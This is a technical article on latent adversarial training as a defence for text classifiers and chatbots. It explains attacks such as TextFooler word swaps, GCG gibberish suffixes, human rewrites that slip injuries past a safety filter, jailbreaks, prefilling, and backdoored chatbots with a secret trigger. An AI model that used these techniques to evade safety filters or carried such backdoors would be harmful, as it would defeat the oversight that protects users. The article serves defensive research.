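# Adversarial training on the hidden layers of text classifiers

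## Text classifiers, hidden layers and adversarial examples

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. Text classifiers filter spam, sort film reviews into positive and negative, and screen chatbots' output for harmful content. The most accurate ones are neural networks, but swapping a few words in a text for synonyms, or adding some odd words at the end, can often make them misclassify it even though a human reader would still give it the same label. Researchers call such an altered text an adversarial example.

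Adversarial training is the standard remedy. The developer trains the classifier on the changes that raise its error most. In latent adversarial training (LAT), the developer makes these changes to the numbers the network computes in its hidden layers, rather than to the wording of the text. Developers hope that a network that withstands such changes will also withstand altered texts.

### From a sentence to a loss

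Most of the classifiers in this field are transformers, neural networks that turn a text into a sequence of vectors and revise them layer by layer. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a convenient example because much of the early work on text attacks targeted it. A classifier given the following sentence from a film review should label it "negative": "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality."

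*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and puts a special classification token in front. The network replaces each token's number in the vocabulary with a vector, the token's embedding, then adds a vector for the token's position and another that marks which sentence it belongs to. These sums are the input to the first layer.

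The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers, and each layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for every token. That vector is the token's hidden state after the layer. All the hidden states after one layer form the hidden representation of the text at that layer, so for a text of 20 tokens it is a table of 20 rows and 768 columns, or 15,360 numbers. Within a layer, a step called attention mixes information between tokens, so that the vector for "situations" can come to reflect the word "contrived" beside it. A small feed-forward network (an MLP) then processes each vector separately. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write the whole update in simplified form as

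$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l} + m_t^{l},$$

where $h_t^l$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $l$, and $a$ and $m$ are the contributions of attention and the MLP. A layer adds to the old vector and does not replace it. Any shift in a hidden state therefore carries over into the layers above.

The classification head comes after the last layer. In BERT, it takes a single vector, the final hidden state of the classification token, and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per label. The softmax function then turns the results into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. If the correct label is "negative" and the network gives it a probability of 0.97, the loss is about 0.03; if the probability is 0.03, the loss is about 3.5. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. An attacker changes the text to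 increase it.

Newer classifiers often start from a language model built to generate text. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) replaces the part of such a model that predicts the next token with a classification head. Information in these models flows only from left to right, so the head has to use the hidden state of the last token, the only one that can draw on the whole text.

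### Words allow no small steps

Every operation between the embeddings and the loss is differentiable, so for each number in an embedding or hidden state, one can compute how fast the loss changes as that number increases. These rates of change make up the gradient. A small enough step along the gradient raises the loss, and one can then compute a new gradient and step again.

Tokens can't be changed in small steps. One can write a token as a "one-hot" vector, with a 1 at its place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, and compute a gradient for those entries. But a small step along the gradient gives something like 98 percent "contrived" and 2 percent "engineered", which is not a token. For this reason, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied their perturbations to the word embeddings. A perturbed embedding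 doesn't correspond to any word, and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer, so they proposed the method as a way to make classifiers more accurate, not as a defence.

Finding a real altered text requires a search. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) note in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* that a sentence of $m$ words with $n$ possible substitutes for each has $(n+1)^m$ versions. With ten substitutes for each word, the 12-word review sentence has about 3.1 trillion versions, so practical attacks try only a tiny fraction of them.

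### Three kinds of attack

Attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes white-box attackers, who have the model's parameters and can therefore compute its gradients, from black-box attackers, who can only submit texts and look at the output.

**Word substitution.** *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, a black-box attack. It ranks words by how much the classifier's score changes when each one is deleted. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms and discards any that have a different part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much. If any remaining candidates flip the verdict, the attack keeps the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate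 that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves to the next word. The sentence about contrived situations is one of the paper's examples. Replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" changed a recurrent network's verdict from negative to positive.

The attack is meant to leave a text's correct label unchanged. Human judges gave the original and altered versions the same label for 92 percent of a sample of film-review sentences. Some of the remaining cases may be ordinary disagreement about a vague review, but some of the attack's recorded successes are probably texts whose meaning changed.

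**Gradient-guided token search.** *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box attack that searches for a string of tokens that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests. Howe and colleagues applied it to classifiers. Their version appends ten arbitrary tokens to the text and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vectors at those positions. The gradient estimates how each possible swap would change the loss. The estimate can be wrong because swapping a whole token is a large jump, so the attack uses it only to shortlist 256 tokens for each position. It then runs the classifier on 128 random swaps from the shortlist, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

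The resulting text looks like nonsense. One of their examples is a routine email reporting a failed schedule download, followed by a suffix that begins "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched". Adding the suffix does not make the email spam.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to detect story passages in which a character is injured. They then paid contractors to write passages that contain an injury but that the classifier scores as harmless. A software tool highlighted the tokens with the largest gradients and suggested replacements. With the tool, contractors took 13 minutes on average to write a passage that the first version of the classifier got wrong, compared with 20 minutes without it.

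At the start of one session, the classifier gave an injury score of 0.67 to a passage in which a character expects to "search over a hundred bodies in that building alone". After 22 minutes of edits, the passage included "a hundred mummified rotting bodies in that maze" and a survivor who smuggles something toward a border, and it scored 0.0026. Two manual edits along the way pushed the score back up.

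In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) group TextFooler and GCG together because both edit tokens step by step and differ mainly in how they pick candidates. Human rewriting falls outside this group because a person can change the plot. The result may be far from the original text, so other people have to judge again whether the label still holds. The strength of a human attack also depends on who carries it out. Most of the contractors' successes involved indirect injuries, whereas one of the researchers, after about an hour, got the sentence "His heart exploded, and he died instantly" past the classifier by adding a long clause about ships and espionage.

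### Counting the errors

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still labels correctly after an attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack turns into errors.

A classifier with a low ASR can still be poor. Suppose one classifier gets 180 of 200 reviews right, and an attack flips 45 of those 180. Its clean accuracy is 90 percent, its accuracy under attack is 135/200, or 67.5 percent, and its ASR is 45/180, or 25 percent. A second classifier gets only 120 of the reviews right, and the attack flips 12 of those. Its ASR is only 10 percent, but its accuracy under attack is 108/200, or 54 percent.

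Howe and colleagues exclude texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack, since otherwise they could not tell a lack of robustness from a lack of ability. Altinisik and colleagues instead divide the number of successful attacks by the total number of samples, which would turn the 25 percent above into 22.5 percent.

In 2019 TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0 to 11.5 percent by changing about one word in six, an ASR of roughly 87 percent. Later, much larger networks are not automatically safer. In July 2026 He and colleagues reported an ASR of 97 percent for GCG against an undefended classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different attacks and different review collections.

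All three measures assume a fixed yes or no for each text. Many classifiers produce a score instead, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it counts as a "yes". Ziegler and colleagues counted a rewrite as a success once its score fell below 0.05, but for the finished filter they chose thresholds between 0.0017 and 0.0021. The passage with the mummified bodies scored 0.0026, so it would pass a filter set at 0.05 but not the stricter one. The stricter filter also rejects about a quarter of harmless passages.

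ROC-AUC avoids the need to choose a threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots, for every possible threshold, the share of injurious texts the classifier catches against the share of harmless texts it wrongly rejects. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen injurious text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses ROC-AUC on the injury task because it takes both kinds of error into account.

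### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training makes the attack a part of training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gave the idea its usual mathematical form, a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples. The inner problem is to find the perturbation $\delta$, no larger than the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that the loss stays low even under that perturbation. Ordinary training is the special case in which $\delta$ is always zero. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly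 for a deep network, and the usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and brings $\delta$ back within the budget after each one.

The formula suits images, where adding a small amount to every pixel gives another image. For text, $x+\delta$ has no obvious meaning, so we have to choose where in the network to add the perturbation. We can split the classifier into three parts: *embed*, which turns tokens into vectors; *lower*, the layers up to a chosen point; and *upper*, the remaining layers and the head.

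| Where the perturbation enters | Output under perturbation | Limit on the adversary | Name of the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | upper(lower(embed(x′))) | A rule about texts, such as ten added tokens | Token-space adversarial training |
| Embeddings | upper(lower(embed(x) + δ)) | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | Embedding-space adversarial training |
| Hidden layer | upper(lower(embed(x)) + δ) | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | Latent adversarial training (LAT) |

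In the top row, x′ is a real text that someone could send to the classifier, and finding it takes a search. In the other two rows, gradient steps find the perturbation, but the shifted vectors may not correspond to any text. Casper and colleagues say explicitly that they do not expect an attacker to manipulate the hidden layers. They use the perturbation there as a stand-in for failures that the developer cannot foresee, and experiments are needed to test whether it is a good one.

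Researchers use the word "latent" differently. Altinisik and colleagues describe perturbations of word embeddings as perturbations in "latent space". Casper and colleagues note that one can regard the embeddings as the network's first latent state, but they treat embedding-space training as the baseline against which they compare LAT. He and colleagues reserve "latent" for the intermediate layers and call the embedding version "continuous adversarial training". A "latent" perturbation may therefore not involve a hidden layer, and the only way to be sure is to check which vectors the adversary shifted.

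## How a worst-case perturbation of a hidden layer is computed and trained on

In the formulas below, $f$ stands for the part of the classifier up to the chosen hidden layer (*embed* and *lower* in the table above), and $g$ for the rest (*upper*). For a text $x$, $f(x)$ is the hidden representation $h$, and $g(h)$ is the set of label probabilities. Casper and colleagues give the LAT objective as

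$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of $f$ and $g$ together. Each training text gets its own perturbation $\delta_i$, a table of numbers with the same shape as the hidden representation.

The budget $\varepsilon$ usually limits the perturbation's Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), which perturbs word embeddings, takes this norm over all the tokens at once, so the adversary can spread a shift over twenty tokens or use the whole budget on one.

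The objective above contains only the loss under perturbation. He and colleagues add the ordinary loss to it, so that the network also trains on the unshifted hidden states:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(g(f(x)),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(g(f(x)+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the adversarial part. They use $\lambda=1$, which counts both parts equally.

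### One training step

For one text, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the text through the whole network. This gives the hidden representation $h$ and the clean loss.
2. Draw a random starting shift $\delta$ within the budget.
3. Add $\delta$ to $h$, run the upper layers, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$.
4. Move $\delta$ a fixed distance $\alpha$ along the gradient. If it is now longer than $\varepsilon$, shrink it to length $\varepsilon$ without changing its direction.
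5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until $\delta$ has moved $K$ times.
6. Hold $\delta$ fixed, compute the loss at $h+\delta$, add it to the clean loss, and update the weights to reduce the sum.

Steps 3 to 5 are PGD, which despite its name climbs the loss here. In symbols, each repetition is

$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\left(\delta+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\delta\,\ell}{\|\nabla_\delta\,\ell\|_2}\right),$$

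where $\Pi$ is the shrinking in step 4. Dividing the gradient by its own norm makes every step equally long, however steep or flat the loss is at that point.

He and colleagues take eight steps of length $\varepsilon/5$. Five steps would be enough to move a shift from the centre of the permitted region to its edge, and the rest let it move along the edge to a point where the loss is higher. They shift only the last 20 tokens of each text, because the attacks they care about add tokens at the end. Miyato and colleagues took a single step of length $\varepsilon$ from the unperturbed point. This finds the exact maximum if the loss is linear within the permitted region, and an approximation otherwise.

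In step 6, Miyato and colleagues treat the shift as a constant. It depends on the weights, but they deliberately don't backpropagate through its computation, so each update is an ordinary training step on a shifted example.

Many networks train with dropout, which sets a random selection of internal values to zero on each pass. This can interfere with the search for a worst-case perturbation, because each gradient step attacks a slightly different network if the selection changes between steps. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep the same selection for all the steps on a given batch. On RTE, a small inference task, this raised their method's median accuracy from 87.1 to 88.1 percent.

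To check how reliably PGD finds the maximum, Zhu and colleagues ran it from 100 different random shifts on a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with a budget of one percent of the embeddings' norm. All the runs ended at almost the same loss. This suggests that PGD is reliable for small shifts of embeddings, but it doesn't show whether the same is true for larger budgets or for hidden layers.

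The weight update trains the layers above the perturbation to produce the correct label for both $h$ and $h+\delta$, which flattens the loss around the hidden states of the training texts. The layers below process only the original text, but because $\delta$ is added to their output, the gradient at $h+\delta$ passes directly back to them. Their update moves $h$ to a region where the upper layers still predict the correct label after a shift, typically further from the boundary between the labels.

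This procedure does not directly train the lower layers to keep $h$ steady when a word changes. If swapping "totally" for "fully" moves $h$ by $3\varepsilon$, the new $h$ is well outside the region that training covered.

### A worked example

Suppose that the hidden representation has only two numbers, $h=(1,\,0.5)$, and that the upper part of the network is just a linear head with weights $w=(2,\,-1)$. The correct label is "positive". The head computes the margin

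$$m=w\cdot h=2\times1-1\times0.5=1.5$$

and gives "positive" the probability $1/(1+e^{-m})$, which is 0.82. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, or 0.20. A margin below zero would mean a wrong verdict.

With a budget of $\varepsilon=0.5$, the most damaging shift points directly against $w$. The length of $w$ is $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, so the shift is

$$\delta=-0.5\times\frac{(2,\,-1)}{2.24}\approx(-0.45,\;0.22).$$

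The perturbation moves the hidden state to $(0.55,\,0.72)$. The margin falls by $0.5\times2.24\approx1.12$, to 0.38, and the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.52. The classification is still correct, but only narrowly. One gradient step is enough here because the gradient of a linear head has the same direction everywhere. In a deep network, the direction changes as the hidden state moves, which is why the method takes repeated steps.

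A random shift of the same length does much less harm. In this example, half of all directions raise the margin, and the average loss over all directions is about 0.25. The gap widens as the number of dimensions grows. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random vector's component along any fixed direction is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ of the vector's length. For a hidden state of 768 numbers, that is 3.6 percent. With the same margin, weight length and budget, a random shift would typically change the margin by about 0.04, compared with 1.12 for the worst-case shift.

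Miyato and colleagues reject what they call a common misconception, that adversarial training amounts to training on noisy examples. Casper and colleagues compare latent adversarial training (LAT) with random-perturbation training to check whether searching for the worst direction helps more than random shifts of equal size.

### What the inner loop costs

Ordinary training needs one forward pass and one backward pass per example. PGD with $K$ steps adds $K$ more of each before the weights change. The steps can't run in parallel because each one starts from the perturbation the previous step produced.

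He and colleagues put numbers on this for a network with $N$ weights and a text of $T$ tokens. A forward pass takes about $2NT$ arithmetic operations. A backward pass that computes only the gradient for the shift takes up to another $2NT$, less if it can stop at a high layer. For LAT with $K$ steps, their estimate of the total is

$$2(K+3)NT+2K\rho NT+8NT,$$

where $\rho$ is roughly the fraction of layers above the shift. They applied the shift at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, so $\rho$ is 27/32. Eight steps then bring the total to 43.5$NT$, or 167 trillion operations for a 512-token text. An ordinary training step takes about 6$NT$, so LAT costs about seven times as much, and the search for the shift accounts for two-thirds of its bill. Storing $h$ and restarting each forward pass from there would save only about 6 percent, because most of the network lies above layer 4.

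One way to reduce computation is to take fewer steps. Zhu and colleagues used two or three on most of their tasks, but they cite earlier work which found that PGD training with few steps leaves a highly uneven loss surface that a stronger attack can exploit.

Each backward pass in the search for the worst-case shift can also yield the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. Standard PGD training discards that gradient on all but the last pass. *FreeLB* averages the weight gradients from all $K$ passes and then updates the weights once, so the network trains on the intermediate shifts too. By contrast, He and colleagues search for the shift on a pruned copy of the network.

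### How a network can get round the budget

The effect of a budget of 0.5 depends on how large the hidden states are. If training doubles every hidden state in the worked example, $h$ becomes $(2,\,1)$ and the margin rises to 3.0. The worst-case shift still lowers the margin by only 1.12, so the loss under attack drops from 0.52 to 0.14. This improves the training objective but not the attack success rate, because doubling every margin changes none of their signs, and the classifier therefore labels every text, altered or not, as it did before.

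The head's weights can shrink at the same time, which makes the problem harder to notice. If $h$ doubles and $w$ halves, the probabilities for every text stay the same, but the loss under attack still falls.

| Change to the example | $h$ | $w$ | $\varepsilon$ | Clean loss | Worst-case margin | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.5) | (2, −1) | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
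| Hidden states doubled | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.88 | 0.14 |
| Hidden states doubled, weights halved | (2, 1) | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| The same, with the budget doubled too | (2, 1) | (1, −0.5) | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

The remedy in the last row is to let the budget grow with the hidden states. When Casper and colleagues compared layers, they set $\varepsilon$ to a fixed proportion of the norm of the activations in each batch. Without a rule like this, the same $\varepsilon$ could be a severe test at one layer and a trivial one at another.

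Miyato and colleagues foresaw that a network could make perturbations to its word embeddings insignificant by learning very large embeddings. They fixed the scale of the embeddings instead of the budget. Before adding the perturbation, they subtract the average embedding from each word's embedding and divide by the standard deviation, weighting words by their frequency in the training texts. Doubling all the embeddings then has no effect, since the division cancels it. Zhu and colleagues left their embeddings unnormalised, so nothing in their method prevents the network from enlarging them. However, they were fine-tuning networks that had already learned their embeddings, which probably gives the embeddings less opportunity to grow than longer training would.

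A single scale for the whole layer may still be too crude, because some entries in a hidden state vary far more between texts than others. Casper and colleagues tried a normalised distance that multiplies each entry of the shift by that entry's standard deviation in the current batch, which is kept above a small minimum. The adversary can then move a variable entry further than a nearly constant one, and the permitted shifts grow with the activations. They found no clear difference in results between this distance and the plain norm, on images or on text.

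They also clip every shifted activation to the range between the smallest and largest unshifted activations in the batch, so that training isn't wasted on hidden states that no text could produce. Clipping does not stop the network from escaping the perturbation by enlarging its activations, because the permitted range grows with them while an absolute $\varepsilon$ stays fixed. The limit is also loose, since each entry can stay within the range while the combination of entries is one that no text produces.

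Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, rescales each token's vector to a fixed mean and variance, then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. It controls the size of the vectors being perturbed, apart from the effect of the learned scale, but only if the perturbation is added after the normalisation. Casper and colleagues cite earlier methods that added it there.

If the perturbation $\delta$ is added before normalisation, training can more easily weaken its effect by scaling up the hidden state $h$. Doubling $h$ leaves the normalised vector unchanged on clean texts but halves the relative size of $\delta$. BERT normalises at the end of each layer, so its hidden states are already normalised. Llama models normalise before the attention step and the MLP, and the running sum that carries the hidden state from layer to layer has no fixed scale.

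In practice, developers choose $\varepsilon$ by trial and error. He and colleagues tried combinations of layer and budget and report the best, which used budgets of 1.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.5 for Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.5 for Pythia-1.4B. Qwen's larger budget does not necessarily mean that it withstood a stronger adversary, because the three networks' activations may differ in size. Casper and colleagues concede that the perturbation size is hard to interpret and that they know of no principled way to choose it.

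### What the adversary aims for

The adversary described so far raises the loss on the correct label. This requires a labelled text and doesn't control which wrong answer the network gives. One alternative objective removes the need for a label, and another targets a specific wrong answer.

Virtual adversarial training drops the label. Its adversary looks for the shift that changes the network's prediction most, whatever that prediction is:

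$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathrm{KL}\big[\,g(h)\;\big\|\;g(h+\delta)\,\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. The weight update then reduces this divergence, so that the network gives nearly the same probabilities with and without the shift.

The divergence is at its minimum at $\delta=0$, so its gradient there is zero and gives no search direction. Miyato and colleagues therefore start from a small random shift, compute the gradient at that point and rescale it to length $\varepsilon$. Because the divergence is approximately quadratic near $\delta=0$, this amounts to one round of the power method, a standard procedure for finding the direction in which such a function grows fastest.

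The virtual loss needs no labels, so it can also be used on unlabelled texts. On short film reviews, Miyato and colleagues used 64 texts per update for the losses that need labels and 512 for the virtual loss. However, the method stabilizes wrong predictions as readily as right ones. If the network classifies a negative review as positive, the virtual loss trains it to keep that prediction under perturbation, and only the ordinary loss on labelled texts can correct it. Miyato and colleagues perturbed word embeddings. Casper and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Shunsuke Kitada and Hitoshi Iyatomi that applied the idea to the attention step of small, BERT-sized networks.

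In targeted LAT the adversary pushes the network toward one particular wrong output. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed it for chatbots. Each of their training items for resisting jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a chatbot's safety training, consists of a harmful request, a refusal $c$ and a harmful answer $r$. The adversary shifts the hidden states of the request to minimise

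$$-\log P(r\mid h+\delta)\;-\;\log\big(1-P(c\mid h+\delta)\big),$$

which makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. The chatbot then trains under that shift on the same formula with $r$ and $c$ exchanged. A further loss, on ordinary requests without any shift, keeps it useful. They found that shifting several layers at once usually worked better than shifting one, and settled on four, each with its own budget.

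They also compared this with an untargeted version, in which the adversary only pushes the chatbot away from its refusal. On Llama-3-8B, the untargeted version was about as good or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against GCG and against prefilling, where the attacker writes the opening words of the chatbot's answer. A chatbot can fail to refuse in countless ways, many of them gibberish, so a targeted adversary probably pushes it toward outputs closer to what a real attacker wants. However, the untargeted version did less damage to general performance.

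Sheshadri and colleagues had more striking results on backdoors. They took five chatbots that other researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests whenever a secret trigger appeared, and tried to remove this behaviour without knowing the trigger. For the trigger "SpyL4bb", a model that scores the safety of responses gave the original chatbot −6.95. Ordinary preference training raised the score to −1.27, and adding targeted LAT to that training raised it to 2.78. They also report that LAT is hard to tune, and that the choice of data, layers and budget affected the results.

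For a classifier with two labels, the targeted and untargeted objectives lead to the same shift, because the two probabilities add up to one and lowering one raises the other. This applies to spam filters, the injury classifier and classifiers that sort film reviews into positive and negative. The choice of target only matters with more labels, as with the Wikipedia articles that Miyato and colleagues sorted into 14 categories. Even then, there is less reason to choose a target than with chatbots, since every output is a valid label and the perturbation can't make the model produce gibberish.

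### The same method as a penalty on the gradient

For small budgets, the inner maximisation has a simple solution, and it links LAT to an older method. Write $\nabla_h\ell$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden representation. For a short shift, the loss is approximately

$$\ell(h+\delta)\approx\ell(h)+\nabla_h\ell\cdot\delta.$$

Among all shifts no longer than $\varepsilon$, the one that points along the gradient makes the last term largest. That shift is $\delta=\varepsilon\,\nabla_h\ell/\|\nabla_h\ell\|_2$, and substituting it gives

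$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(h+\delta)\approx\ell(h)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_h\ell\|_2.$$

To a first approximation, LAT is ordinary training plus a penalty on how steeply the loss rises around the hidden state, weighted by the budget $\varepsilon$. Adding a clean loss of equal weight makes the objective $2\ell+\varepsilon\|\nabla_h\ell\|_2$, which halves the penalty relative to the loss.

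In the worked example the gradient has a norm of 0.41. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula predicts that the loss rises by 0.041, and it actually rises by 0.045. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the predicted rise is 0.20 and the actual rise is 0.32. The gap arises because the loss curves upward as the margin shrinks, which a linear approximation doesn't capture. In a deep network the approximation can overestimate or underestimate the rise, and the loss can increase sharply a short distance from $h$ even if the gradient at $h$ is small. PGD can find such an increase if it lies within the budget, which is the main reason to run the extra steps.

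The penalty also has the scale problem. For the linear head, the gradient is the weight vector multiplied by the probability of the wrong label, so its norm falls as the network becomes more confident. Doubling $h$ in the example cuts the norm from 0.41 to 0.11 without changing any predictions.

Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2016), in *Learning Robust Representations of Text*, trained text classifiers with this kind of penalty, eight years before Casper and colleagues' experiments. They minimised

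$$\ell+\lambda\left\|\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial h}\right\|_2,$$

where $\lambda$ is now the weight of the penalty. Their network was a convolutional one, which slides small filters over three to five neighbouring words at a time. It keeps the strongest response of each filter, and the 384 resulting numbers form $h$. Only a linear layer and a softmax lie above it, much as in the worked example.

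The penalty needs no inner loop because it comes directly from the gradient at $h$. However, reducing the gradient's norm requires second derivatives. This added little time on a small network, where training took 35 to 40 minutes on a two-core processor, compared with about 30 without the penalty.

Li and colleagues tested the classifiers on four collections of sentences. To imitate typos and unknown words, they replaced each word in the test sentences with a placeholder with a probability of up to 30 percent. They also trained on film reviews and tested on product reviews, and the other way round. They mainly compared their method with dropout on the same 384 numbers, which is a kind of random perturbation of the hidden layer. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the best of three settings for dropout and the best of four for the penalty.

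| Test | Neither | Dropout | Gradient penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 30% of words masked | 76.5 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 77.3 |
| Subjective or objective sentences, 30% masked | 89.8 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 90.1 |
| Product reviews, 30% masked | 77.9 | 79.3 | 79.6 | 79.7 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, 30% masked | 77.8 | 78.2 | 78.8 | 79.1 |
| Trained on film reviews, tested on product reviews | 67.5 | 71.6 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
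| Trained on product reviews, tested on film reviews | 61.0 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.4 |

The penalty beats dropout in every row, but by at most 0.6 points, and it had one more setting to choose from. Dropout alone gave most of the improvement on unfamiliar product reviews. Too strong a penalty lowered accuracy on unmasked film reviews, which fell from 80.5 to 79.3 percent with $\lambda=1$.

None of these tests involved an attacker. Random masking rarely hits the words that matter most, whereas TextFooler searches for them, so we can't infer from the gains how well the classifiers would have withstood deliberate word substitutions. The LAT experiments of 2024 and 2026 again used PGD to search for the shift, and tested the resulting classifiers on texts that people or search programs had altered to cause errors.

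## Where in the network the perturbation is applied

A developer who uses LAT has to choose which layer to perturb. The choice affects what the adversary can do and which weights have to withstand the attack.

Suppose the adversary shifts the hidden states after layer 4 of a 32-layer network. The shift then passes through 28 more layers before it reaches the classification head, and attention spreads it from token to token on the way. He and colleagues write its direct effect on the last token's attention output in the next layer as

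$$\sum_t \alpha_{T,t}\,W_V\,\Delta_t,$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the shift in the hidden state of token $t$, $W_V$ is a matrix that attention applies to every token's vector, and $\alpha_{T,t}$ is the weight of token $t$ in the update of the last token, $T$. The shift also changes the attention weights themselves, and the MLPs transform the result further. The adversary has to find a direction that still does damage after all this, and training adjusts all 28 layers to resist it.

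After the last layer, there is almost nothing left for the shift to pass through. BERT's head reads only the classification token, so shifting any other token has no effect and the whole budget goes into one vector. This is the linear head of the worked example, for which the worst-case loss has an exact formula:

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(m-\varepsilon\|w\|_2)}\right).$$

The hidden state in that example lies $m/\|w\|_2=1.5/2.24=0.67$ from the boundary between the labels, so any perturbation budget above 0.67 lets the adversary change the predicted label. The adversary doesn't need to know anything about the text beyond its label, because the most damaging direction is the same for every text with that label. Training against such shifts adjusts the head and moves the hidden states away from the boundary, but no transformer layer processes a perturbed vector.

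In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) compared depths directly, but on a chatbot, Qwen3-8B, rather than a classifier. They applied targeted LAT to 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people". The adversary shifts the hidden states so that the chatbot agrees with the statement, and training makes it disagree despite the shift. They measured how often the chatbot gave harmful answers to harmful requests and jailbreaks. When they confined the adversary to one layer, layers 8 to 16 of 36 gave the largest improvement, and the embedding layer and final layers were markedly less effective. Their explanation is that processing in the middle layers has moved beyond surface features of the words but has not yet determined the output.

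They describe this comparison without figures. If the budget was the same at every layer, scale may also explain some of the difference, since hidden states in networks of this type usually grow with depth. For classifiers under attacks that append tokens, He and colleagues got their best results from earlier layers: layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-1.4B, and layer 8 in Qwen-2.5-3B.

Developers can also shift several layers at once. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) shifts four, at roughly 20, 45, 70 and 90 percent of the network's depth. In a 36-layer network these are layers 7, 16, 25 and 32, so the top four layers are not shifted directly. Merzouk and colleagues found that shifting the embeddings and four layers together reached a given attack success rate in fewer training steps than shifting any single layer did.

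### Limits on the adversary

An adversary inside the network can easily be too strong. If it can rewrite the whole hidden representation, it can replace a negative review's representation with a positive review's. The upper layers then output "positive", which is correct for the hidden states they received. Training them to output "negative" anyway would train them to ignore the lower layers.

One precaution is to keep the adversary out of the last few layers, where it can control the output without disturbing what the network has already computed about the text. In a language model, a large perturbation to the final hidden state is enough to produce any chosen word. Only a few layers should be excluded, even in a very deep network, because the adversary can't expose faults that arise in those layers, and developers have to look for them by other means.

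The developer can also limit the size of the changes and make them sparse, for example by letting the adversary alter at most a tenth of the activations in a layer. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits their size, but a Euclidean norm doesn't make them sparse, and PGD typically changes every entry a little.

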